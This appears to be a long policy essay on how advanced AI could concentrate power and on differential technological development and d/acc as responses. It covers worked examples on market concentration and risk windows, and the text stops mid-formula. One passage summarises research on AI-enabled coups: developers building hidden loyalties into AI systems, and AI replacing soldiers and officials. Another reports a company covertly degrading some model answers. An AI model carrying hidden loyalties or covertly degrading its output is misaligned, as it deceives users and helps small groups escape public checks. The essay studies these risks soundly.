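# Spreading Defensive and Governance Capacity to Counter AI-Driven Concentration of Power: Differential Technological Development and d/acc

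## How AI could concentrate power, and the proposal to spread capacity

Power is concentrated when a few actors can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot effectively check or replace them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power by giving whoever controls the strongest systems an unusual share of the money, labour and force that power depends on. One proposed response is to build protective technology and the capacity for oversight across society. People would then rely less on a single government, or on frontier companies (those training the most capable AI models of their time), for their safety.

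In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The panel rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks of the next five years. It put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation above 10 per cent, even if governments and companies adopt pragmatic mitigations. "Catastrophic" could mean anything from a financial loss of more than $100 billion to authoritarian lock-in, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

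*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from a concentrated AI industry has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Most explanations start from the cost of training AI, from AI that replaces the people rulers need, or from a technical lead that grows by itself.

### The cost of the frontier

Building a frontier model takes chips, data centres, electricity and scarce staff. In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski puts the full cost of a new model in the billions of dollars, though he gives no source. He adds that the universities whose research made modern AI possible can hardly access state-of-the-art systems. Costs this high keep most newcomers out, while the companies that can pay earn revenue that helps fund their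 next model.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that concentration increases further up the supply chain, from the models to the inputs they need. It also draws on older work about how economic power becomes political power. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, and that its economic and political power then reinforce each other. Albert Hirschman made a similar argument about states in 1945, saying that a large country draws smaller partners into trade and then exploits their dependence.

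High costs may not necessarily lead to monopoly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, says there is a good chance that the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. But it treats the question as difficult, because the answer depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to prices, and it allows that governments might redistribute the gains.

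### Rulers who no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people's work. Soldiers have to obey, clerks have to process orders, taxpayers have to earn taxable income, and any of them can refuse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, ask what happens to this dependence once AI can do most of the work. Their premise is that states and large companies look after ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by vote or by revolt. A state that lives on income tax gains from good schools because educated citizens earn more. A company that needs scarce engineers pays them well.

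If AI did nearly every paid task better or more cheaply than people, employers would buy computing capacity instead of hiring. Wages would fall, and income would shift to whoever owned the machines. Governments would rely more on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers, so a school would no longer pay for itself through its pupils' later taxes. Citizens with no valuable labour to withhold would also have little leverage to object if the school lost its funding. A generous government might tax AI to pay everyone an income, but it would risk falling behind states that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse. They suggest watching for it in the public accounts. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per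 cent of Saudi Arabia's. A rich country that came to depend on AI for revenue as those two depend on oil would be well on its way to the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the World Bank, in the passage Drago and Laine quote, blames war, instability and authoritarian rule, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of incentives alone.

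A more telling comparison, which they borrow from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Resource income did not determine the outcome, and Eibl and Hertog instead attribute the difference to fear of revolt, arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of one. Norway's citizens also benefited from its resources, but because the country already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

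Drago and Laine accept Norway as an escape, but a narrow one, since few countries are governed so well. They reject Oman as an escape because a ruler who concedes under threat can take the concession back, and they argue that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have little to fear from a revolt. Much of their case depends on this last claim, which cannot be tested against the oil states because oil still needs some workers and armies still need soldiers. *How to Count AIs* is more hopeful about politics, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Norway's record supports that hope only for countries whose institutions are strong before the windfall comes.

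The same loss of dependence could also happen suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize a state once AI can do the work of its soldiers and officials. Leaders could replace personnel with systems loyal to them alone. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others deploy, and the three researchers propose audits and other safeguards against this. A few officials could also keep for themselves AI that outperforms any human at hacking, weapons design or strategy. A coup can fail when enough soldiers refuse to take part, and a machine army removes that chance. Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier, because fewer people would have to cooperate but permissions written in code might also restrain a commander more tightly than custom does.

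### A lead that compounds

If AI systems do AI research, each model helps to build its successor, and the company with the best model also has the best researchers. This could widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival, that both follow the same path, and that capability can be measured on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months, the same six-month lead makes it four times as capable. The leader might also lengthen its lead by keeping its best model for its own research.

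In April 2025, Drago and Laine doubted that the lead would keep growing this way, but did not rule it out. They expected AI to improve quickly where researchers have huge datasets or digital tasks that quickly show whether an attempt succeeded, and less predictably elsewhere. They also thought that robotics would hold back changes in the physical world. If so, the first company to automate its research would not necessarily win, because rivals would have time to catch up.

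### Spreading defence and oversight

Fear of misuse also encourages concentration of power. If a model could help someone engineer a pandemic, the obvious response is to limit control of it to very few people, by locking down AI laboratories or moving the work into one national project. Drago and Laine think this response is the most likely way to bring about the intelligence curse. They would make the world more resistant to attacks and accidents, put AI in the hands of ordinary people, and tie institutions more closely to the public. For the first of these, they propose defensive technology, which mainly makes attacks or accidents harder, less harmful or easier to recover from. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for fast-growing pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. These defences have to come early, because the spread of powerful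 AI also helps people who want to do harm. Oversight needs people outside the frontier companies who can test models, and officials who can act on what they find.

The strategy draws on two ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development (DTD) is to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in 2023. It means accelerating technologies that favour defence and spread power, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. A single state laboratory that developed vaccines before it developed anything dangerous would satisfy DTD but not d/acc, because it would not spread power.

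Drago and Laine illustrate how the choice of technology can shift power with an ancient case from the work of McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so it armed a small elite of charioteers who dominated the battlefield. Iron later armed whole infantries, power spread, and economic inequality fell. But the case is a poor example of deliberate steering, because nobody took up ironworking in order to weaken the charioteers.

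### Access, production and control

"Spreading AI" can mean spreading access, production or control. Access is the ability to use a technology, production is the ability to make it, and control is the power to change the rules or withdraw the supply. In a town's water supply, for example, every house with a tap has access, the company that runs the only treatment works handles production, and whoever sets the tariff and can close the valve has control. Laying pipes to another thousand homes would widen only access. A second treatment works would spread production, but not control if the same board licensed both works and could revoke either licence. Giving residents the right to elect the board would spread control without widening access.

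A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a chatbot and still control the terms, as a water company does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) grants that large companies can make advanced capabilities widely available, but argues that their hold on computing power, models and distribution can create dependencies that smaller firms, and even governments, find hard to escape. Its practical test for control is whether the people affected can understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A competing product that exists only in theory does not meet that test. Konwinski gives a 2026 example in which a policy allowed Anthropic to degrade some of its model's answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be training a rival system. The company reversed the policy after criticism.

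Konwinski's remedy is a publicly supported research commons with its own computing power. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, so even this would only partly spread production.

### Two measures of concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), for which one squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, it approaches zero in a market of many similar small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. American agencies generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. For four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

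HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Srinivasan and Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient in *Quantifying Decentralization* as a simple measure of how decentralised a blockchain is. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. *SoK* (2025) defines the coefficient as the smallest number of parties who together hold more than half of a resource, though some researchers set the threshold at 51 per cent. In the example, the largest company has 40 per cent and the largest two have 70 per cent, so the coefficient is 2.

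*Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) connects the two figures. A party with more than half of the total adds more than 50², or 2,500, to the HHI, so an HHI of 2,500 or less rules out a majority holder. A higher HHI does not prove that there is one, as the four companies show.

Neither figure changes when a market grows but each company's share stays the same. If the four companies serve 40, 30, 20 and 10 million people and each doubles its users, twice as many people have access, but the HHI is still 3,000 and the coefficient is still 2.

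The figures can also improve without any change in who has control. Suppose the largest company stops selling directly and supplies its model through ten resellers, each with 4 per cent of the market. Counting sellers now gives an HHI of 1,560, below the American threshold, and a coefficient of 3, but all ten resellers still depend on one company that can cut them off. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) makes the general objection that such calculations show shares but omit the dependencies between the parties, and that decentralisation lies in those dependencies.

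The Nakamoto coefficient has another limit outside blockchains. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) explains that it assumes a threshold at which a coalition can control the whole system. Many blockchains have such a threshold, but a chatbot market does not, because two companies with 70 per cent of the users cannot rewrite the other two companies' products.

### The three-link test

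A count of new tools or users therefore cannot show that the strategy works. The three-link test checks any piece of evidence for whether the effort changed what people built, whether defence improved, and whether control became less concentrated.

A fund might pay for software that finds security flaws, but the developers may have meant to write it anyway, in which case the fund only changed who paid. Even if the software exists because of the fund, hospitals are safer only if their staff install it and repair the flaws it finds before attackers, who may have the same software, exploit them. If they manage this and break-ins fall, but every hospital now rents the software from one frontier company that can raise the price or switch it off, defence has improved while control has become more concentrated. Conversely, a company that publishes a model for anyone to run gives up some control,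 but may leave defenders no better off.

Drago and Laine expect better defence to help keep power dispersed, because fewer disasters would give governments less reason to centralise. By their own account, this political forecast covers only some disasters. They expect small incidents to change policy little or not at all, and dramatic moves towards centralisation to follow a large attack in which AI clearly played a part, or a rogue system that killed many people or was caught trying to. On this reasoning, a tool that stops only everyday break-ins would do little to limit centralisation, though it may be well worth having for other reasons.

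## Theory: changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, a paper about threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom (2002) doubted that any ban on the most dangerous technologies could be enforced well enough. If a technology is feasible and profitable, somebody will probably develop it, because the world has many independent states and limited surveillance, and some inventions don't need rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but it would not protect against a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after one release.

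Governments and funders can still influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. DTD is based on this. Bostrom especially wanted to speed up technologies that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. In nanotechnology, the building of machines with atomic precision, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology that many people already share is very hard to contain.

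### If every technology arrives eventually

Bostrom set out the technological completion conjecture in 2009 and again in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg notes that Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s and that engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg concedes that the conjecture is false if taken literally, since there are far more possible machines than anyone could ever build, but he thinks it matters as a claim about significant capabilities that at least some person or small group wants.

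Bostrom argued that research policy matters even if the conjecture is true, in passages that *Differential technological development*, an online summary of the idea, quotes at length. Funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and the technology's effects depend partly on all three. The opposing argument is that cutting funding for a risky field is futile because another country will carry on. Bostrom pointed out that scientists almost never call it futile to increase their funding. He wrote that they may simply be biased, but that a country could also have a selfish reason to keep funding the field. If a technology brings its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everybody, and somebody will build it anyway, each country may as well collect the benefit.

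The order in which technologies arrive can have lasting effects because the first technology in a field attracts investment, sets the standard, gathers users and shapes the laws that later ones must meet. Sandberg adds that many inventions arrive long after they become feasible, so their order is partly accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. Had vaccines come first, he argues, the New World would have escaped massive pandemics. This would have required the people who had the vaccine to share it with those who needed it.

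### The exposure window

Suppose a risky technology arrives in year 10 and its defence in year 14, and each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.98, so the chance of getting through all four is 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. The cumulative risk is therefore:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent.

If a research programme brings the defence forward to year 12, the exposure lasts two years and the risk falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0 per cent. Delaying the risky technology from year 10 to year 12 has the same effect. Both technologies still arrive, so the risk would fall even if the completion conjecture were true.

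Delaying the threat by two years is equivalent to bringing the defence forward by two years only if the two dates are independent. If engineers cannot start on the defence until the threat has arrived, the delay moves the threat to year 12 and the defence to year 16, and the risk is still 7.8 per cent. The calculation also assumes a perfect defence. If the defence instead leaves a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the total risk from year 10 to year 30 is about 14.9 per cent. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts this only to about 12.2 per cent, because much of the risk comes after the defence has arrived.

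*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which people face once, during a transition. The paper treats the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as probably the largest step risk. Delaying it then helps only through what people do with the extra time, such as research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If that research brings diminishing returns, another year of waiting will eventually add more danger from other new technologies than it removes. On this view, a year's delay may well be worthwhile, but a delay of several centuries would not be.

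*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally models how quickly to scale up a technology whose safety is uncertain. In the model, a harmful technology can become safe, through new rules or technical fixes, at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. The model assumes that harms are harder to mitigate at large scale, so the rate falls or stays the same as l rises. A government that has missed the chance to delay an invention might therefore still gain time to make it safe by limiting how widely people use it.

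### Speeding up everything

There would be no need to choose between technologies if faster science were enough to make people safer. Moving every invention two years earlier would leave the four-year window unchanged, but doubling the speed of all research would bring the dates in the example to years 5 and 7 and halve the window. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002 for building superintelligence early. He thought superintelligence would make nanotechnology advance so steeply that the gap between dangerous machines and adequate defences would shrink.

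Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. In the example, if attackers also worked twice as fast and the yearly chance of disaster doubled to 4 per cent, two years of exposure would carry a 7.8 per cent risk, the same as before.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a more optimistic model. Large organisations have frontier capabilities, A, and use them for protection. Small organisations, the source of the attacks, have the capabilities of T years ago, a. If capabilities grow at a yearly rate g, then A is (1 + g)ᵀ times a, and:

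safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

Here s and o stand for how readily science yields protective and offensive uses. With a lag of 20 years and s equal to o, defenders are about 1.5 times as capable as attackers at 2 per cent growth, and 2.2 times at 4 per cent. Faster science increases defenders' relative advantage even when o is much larger than s, although attackers also become more capable in absolute terms.

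AI could weaken this result by giving small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they lack. If x is one half, the ratio at 4 per cent growth drops from 2.2 to about 1.4. If x is 1, the advantage disappears at any rate of growth. In this model, protection comes from the gap in capabilities between large organisations and everyone else. A strategy for spreading AI would narrow that gap, so it would need defences that work even when attackers are nearly as well equipped as defenders.

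### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a framework for research policy, using clean energy as their precedent. They proposed looking at how technologies in a portfolio affect one another, whereas earlier efforts at responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Their online summary, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, defines three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying it, and substitutes provide similar benefits at less risk.

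Each kind of technology depends on different people. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever operates the risky technology, so regulation is the natural way to get it adopted. Even a mandate may not be enough. Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Sandberg recounts that military resentment delayed their use for years after they became mandatory. Some units may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

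Funders can support a defensive technology without the consent of the people who create the risk. Virologists disagree about gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new and dangerous properties in the laboratory, but a funder can pay for a vaccine against the whole class of pathogens without waiting for them to agree. A safer substitute for a risky technology, however, helps only if people switch to it, so its backers may need subsidies or restrictions on the older product. For example, some scientists have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. A delivery method without a live virus could achieve the same end more safely, but only if it were cheap enough to use.

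The approach requires somebody who can anticipate or identify a technology's impact and somebody who can change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and they kept this modest claim in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They also think the approach can help late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects are easier to see. In a revised abstract from 2023, they describe it as one way to generate policy options, which still need wider scrutiny, and not as a substitute for other governance.

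### Changing the timing

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests when slowing a technology is realistic. No ban in the review was fully effective, but bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Human reproductive cloning was almost universally condemned after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but the bans on it have held mainly because demand is so low. Bans tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

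Bans also affect open research more than illicit use. Sandberg observes that decades of drug prohibition greatly reduced scientific work on recreational drugs, while production and use remained widespread and criminals kept innovating. A badly designed restriction on a risky field could likewise stop the researchers who would have built defences.

Nielsen still thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can be worth having, just as a lock on a house is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar. He suggests that even without a direct ban, public opposition has stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. By this reasoning, policy and public opinion can change a technology's commercial potential.

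The risk that someone pursues a harmful project also rises with the number of independent developers. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone and the result affects them all. If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With fifty laboratories, it is about 92 per cent.

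Sandberg argues that the same logic helps protective projects. If ten funders each independently have a 20 per cent chance of backing a useful defence, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. This is a good reason to have many funders, provided they can recognise a useful defence. If a project only looks defensive, it again takes only one mistaken funder for it to go ahead.

Speeding up protective technologies may also be politically easier. Convergence Analysis, a research group, tentatively prefers it to cutting funds or restricting knowledge, because people generally like new technology and resist limits on it. A protective project may also bring unrelated benefits, while slowing a risky technology may mean losing some. Money cannot speed up every technology, and Sandberg expects the best results where the technology acts directly on the problem, where people can agree on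 how to measure success, and where developers can improve an existing technical core. He adds that new funding may be especially effective in neglected fields.

### Commercial pressure and rivalry

Markets already encourage some safety improvements. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet aircraft, which crashed three times in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. He calls this a safety loop, in which customers face an immediate and obvious danger and companies profit by reducing it.

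The loop works poorly when the harm falls on third parties, takes years to appear, spreads across many people or is hard to measure. When refrigerator makers replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), they removed a danger to their customers, but the new chemicals damaged the ozone layer. A pandemic engineered with a company's AI model would likewise mostly harm people who never bought the product. Nielsen therefore looks to taxes on risk, public institutions and other collective arrangements to reward protection that customers will not pay for.

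Rivalry between states can make delay even harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. This restraint is less dependable between highly adversarial rivals, which are also likely to find it hardest to agree on a policy of delay.

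### What counts as defensive

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Sandberg asks how anyone else can hope to judge a technology in advance if Cold War military censors could miss the military value of this work.

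He answers that some cases are much easier than others. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Forecasts are also more reliable when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. They are least reliable for general-purpose technologies such as AI, which have many indirect effects.

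Nielsen goes further, objecting that people can agree about what a technology does and still disagree about whether it is defensive. A missile shield stops incoming weapons, but many analysts of President Reagan's proposed shield argued that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and hit back may be a means of devastation or a deterrent, depending partly on the doctrine and institutions of the country that holds it. Some people think brain-computer interfaces would help humans keep up with AI, while others fear that companies or governments would use them to influence users' thoughts. A vaccine can also help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

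Judgements about what counts as DTD also change. In 2002, Bostrom classified work on superintelligence as DTD. Nielsen suspects that few people would do so now, and wonders whether the classification simply follows whichever danger people are discussing most. He has himself come to think it plausible that superintelligence may be essential for building defences.

These objections are strongest against a fixed list of approved technologies. Nielsen himself accepts that fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and he recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators with different outlooks. He is less sure that DTD is a useful category for long-range decisions, and thinks it might be wiser to respond to imminent problems. *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers avoiding dual use another way, by designing technologies that work only when used for defence.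 This might suit some tools, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as defence.

### Who controls the defence

As the example of the state vaccine laboratory illustrated, DTD does not require anyone to spread power. A central authority might find it easier to carry out than a dispersed society. It could override the one laboratory in fifty that misjudged a danger, and a single point of decision is one of Sandberg's conditions for an effective ban. In the worked example, suppose that a ministry confined the risky technology to a few licensed laboratories and so halved the yearly chance of disaster to 1 per cent. Four years of exposure would then carry a risk of about 3.9 per cent, almost the same as if the defence arrived two years earlier without this restriction. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either plan, though the first leaves the ministry in charge of every licence.

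Bostrom's 2002 paper allows for considerable central power. It counts surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, partly because it makes regulation easier to enforce. Even advances that help attack as much as defence count as an advantage when "responsible" countries make them. In the extreme case where a single release of dangerous nanotechnology could destroy the biosphere, Bostrom would have a powerful state or coalition use force against countries that refused regulation. He also calls for traditions that help democracies prosper, but lists them separately from technology. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

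Nielsen also points out that DTD rests on the assumption that more technology will solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power towards the people who build it. He wants a society that strongly prioritises DTD while preserving liberal values. He considered having such a society enforce DTD absolutely, but suspected that this would produce a culture that put safety above everything and suffered for it in the long run. For brain-computer interfaces, he would ask who owns them, how centralised they are, whether open-source versions exist and how many single points of failure they have. The same questions apply to any defensive technology, and applying DTD does not settle them.

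Convergence Analysis proposes a broader version of differential technological development, called "differential progress", which covers any development that reduces risk, including changes in politics and institutions. This would include independent inspectors or stronger legislatures, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. But the test is still whether a change reduces risk, so an inspectorate that answered only to the ruler could pass if it prevented enough accidents.

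## Theory: Buterin's case for defensive, decentralised technology

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster, market-driven technological progress. In *My techno-optimism*, published a month later, Buterin (2023) shared much of this enthusiasm but objected that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He pointed to a chart of life expectancy on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible but small beside the century's gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. He therefore thought that delaying technology by even a decade would be very harmful. But he also argued that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others and that some limit the damage others do, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit to select these technologies.

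So far this is close to Bostrom's DTD, but Buterin departs from it because he fears what governments could do with AI. Distance once limited what rulers could control. Modern transport weakened that limit, but rulers still couldn't watch everybody. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes the passage where Buterin warns that AI could remove this second limit. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or a board of five, keep a whole country under tight control. He complained that far too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group this sort of power and hoping that they use it wisely.

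### Mountains and steppe

Buterin's political argument starts from the offence-defence balance, the resources an attacker needs to succeed relative to those a defender needs to stop the attack. Where attack is easy, a community that wants to be left alone either loses to a stronger neighbour or accepts a protector, who may never leave. Where defence is easy, communities can safely trade with outsiders and tolerate dissent. His main example is Switzerland, which was hard to invade and easy to trade with, and he sees the same combination in island states. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he contrasted these places with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He wants technology to give the rest of the world more of the defensive advantage that mountains provide.

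These are a few chosen cases, and terrain explains only part of them. Despite Switzerland's mountains, Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Buterin (2025) provides a better counterexample in *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay. He says he wants defence like that of Switzerland or Zomia, a region whose people historically lived in near-anarchy, and not like that of medieval lords in their castles. A castle protected the lord from his own peasants as well as from his rivals, so easy defence favours free government only if ordinary people hold the means of defence.

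*You don't understand the offense defense balance*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether spreading defensive technology brings safety. It challenges "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of speeding up defensive technologies until defence dominates. It also questions whether many of the technologies people call defensive would prevent catastrophic conflicts or deter much, particularly between great powers. President Reagan's missile shield supports this doubt, because it might have made a first strike more tempting. Buterin's argument works better for an air filter, which protects the people in a room without giving them a new way to threaten others.

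### Defence without a trusted operator

Buterin keeps DTD's condition that a technology should favour protection and adds that it must not rely on giving more power to a central authority.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows that a technology can be defensive without being decentralised. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, Buterin uses it as an example of defence because equipment in orbit is less likely to break down than equipment on the ground. It could keep a town connected after an invader had cut its cables. But SpaceX operates the satellites and can decide who gets a signal, so the town would not control its connection. Solar panels and batteries, which Buterin also recommends, can be both defensive and decentralised, provided that the manufacturer cannot switch them off remotely. Published plans for a cheap attack drone would spread power, because anyone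 could build one without permission, but they would help attackers more than defenders.

Buterin argues that decentralised technology also needs to be defensive. Some enthusiasts for decentralised AI care little about defence. He thinks their approach might prevent one faction's dictatorship, but that while attack remains easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and then keeping power permanently.

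Others would accept central control for the sake of safety. In an extreme thought experiment of Bostrom's, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He cites Covid-19, where governments had funded research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and coercive distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, so the World Health Organization example is stronger than the one about research funding. It shows how widely a mistake can spread when one body's view carries so much weight.

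A third group supports decentralisation and defence but wants to slow technology down. Buterin replies that delay means giving up large benefits, and that whoever cheats on an agreed slowdown gets ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but doubts that restraint can work forever.

Buterin also cited polls suggesting that people do not want a central solution. In nine polls of his followers, he asked whether they would prefer one organisation to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls are poor evidence about anyone else, though. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising.

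### Four areas of defence

Buterin divides defence into large-scale physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Large-scale physical defence includes satellite links and solar panels. His biological proposals include open-source vaccines, air filters and early-warning systems, and he uses an imagined pandemic in 2042 to illustrate how they would work together.

In the story, labs publish the sequence of a new virus, and a day later owners of pocket air testers can download an update that lets the devices detect it. Prices on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, imply a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. But the pandemic ends mostly because buildings already filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear a mask or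 stay at home when a test indicates they should.

Some made-up numbers show why 60 per cent could be enough. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters in buildings cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.8. If the 60 per cent who follow the advice each pass on 80 per cent fewer infections, the average becomes:

1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94.

An outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number is below 1. Without the filters, the same behaviour would leave the number at 1.56, and the outbreak would keep growing. Filters protect even people who ignore all advice, so a society that has them can manage with less compulsion, although someone has to pay for them years before the virus appears.

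A characteristic cyber-defence technology is the zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Someone with a digital identity card could prove to a website that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth, so she would not have to trust the website to protect them. She would still depend on the government, which can refuse to issue the card.

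For information defence, Buterin repeatedly praises Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. No editor decides which corrections to publish, but X could change the rules or end the scheme, so users' control is limited.

In 2025, Buterin added that technologies that help people survive often also help them prosper. Solar panels provide cheap energy in peacetime, and privacy tools can make people more willing to share medical data for research. These benefits can help such technologies sell, because a household may buy solar panels to cut its bills whether or not it worries about an attack on the grid.

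### Paying for protection

Many defences have no such second use, and Nielsen thinks d/acc has a fundamental gap here. In his 2023 essay, Buterin urges developers to build profitable things that help humanity thrive, but he does not explain how to change markets so that safety becomes more profitable. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen believes the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

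Buterin concedes that decentralisation makes the problem harder. A company that controls a technology can charge for it, while a laboratory that publishes its vaccine recipe gives up its easiest source of income. Even in the areas he cares about, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, most of the leading projects are proprietary.

He looks for an answer in new ways of funding public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell. One is quadratic funding. Members of the public make donations, c, and a sponsor tops up each project until its total reaches:

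(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

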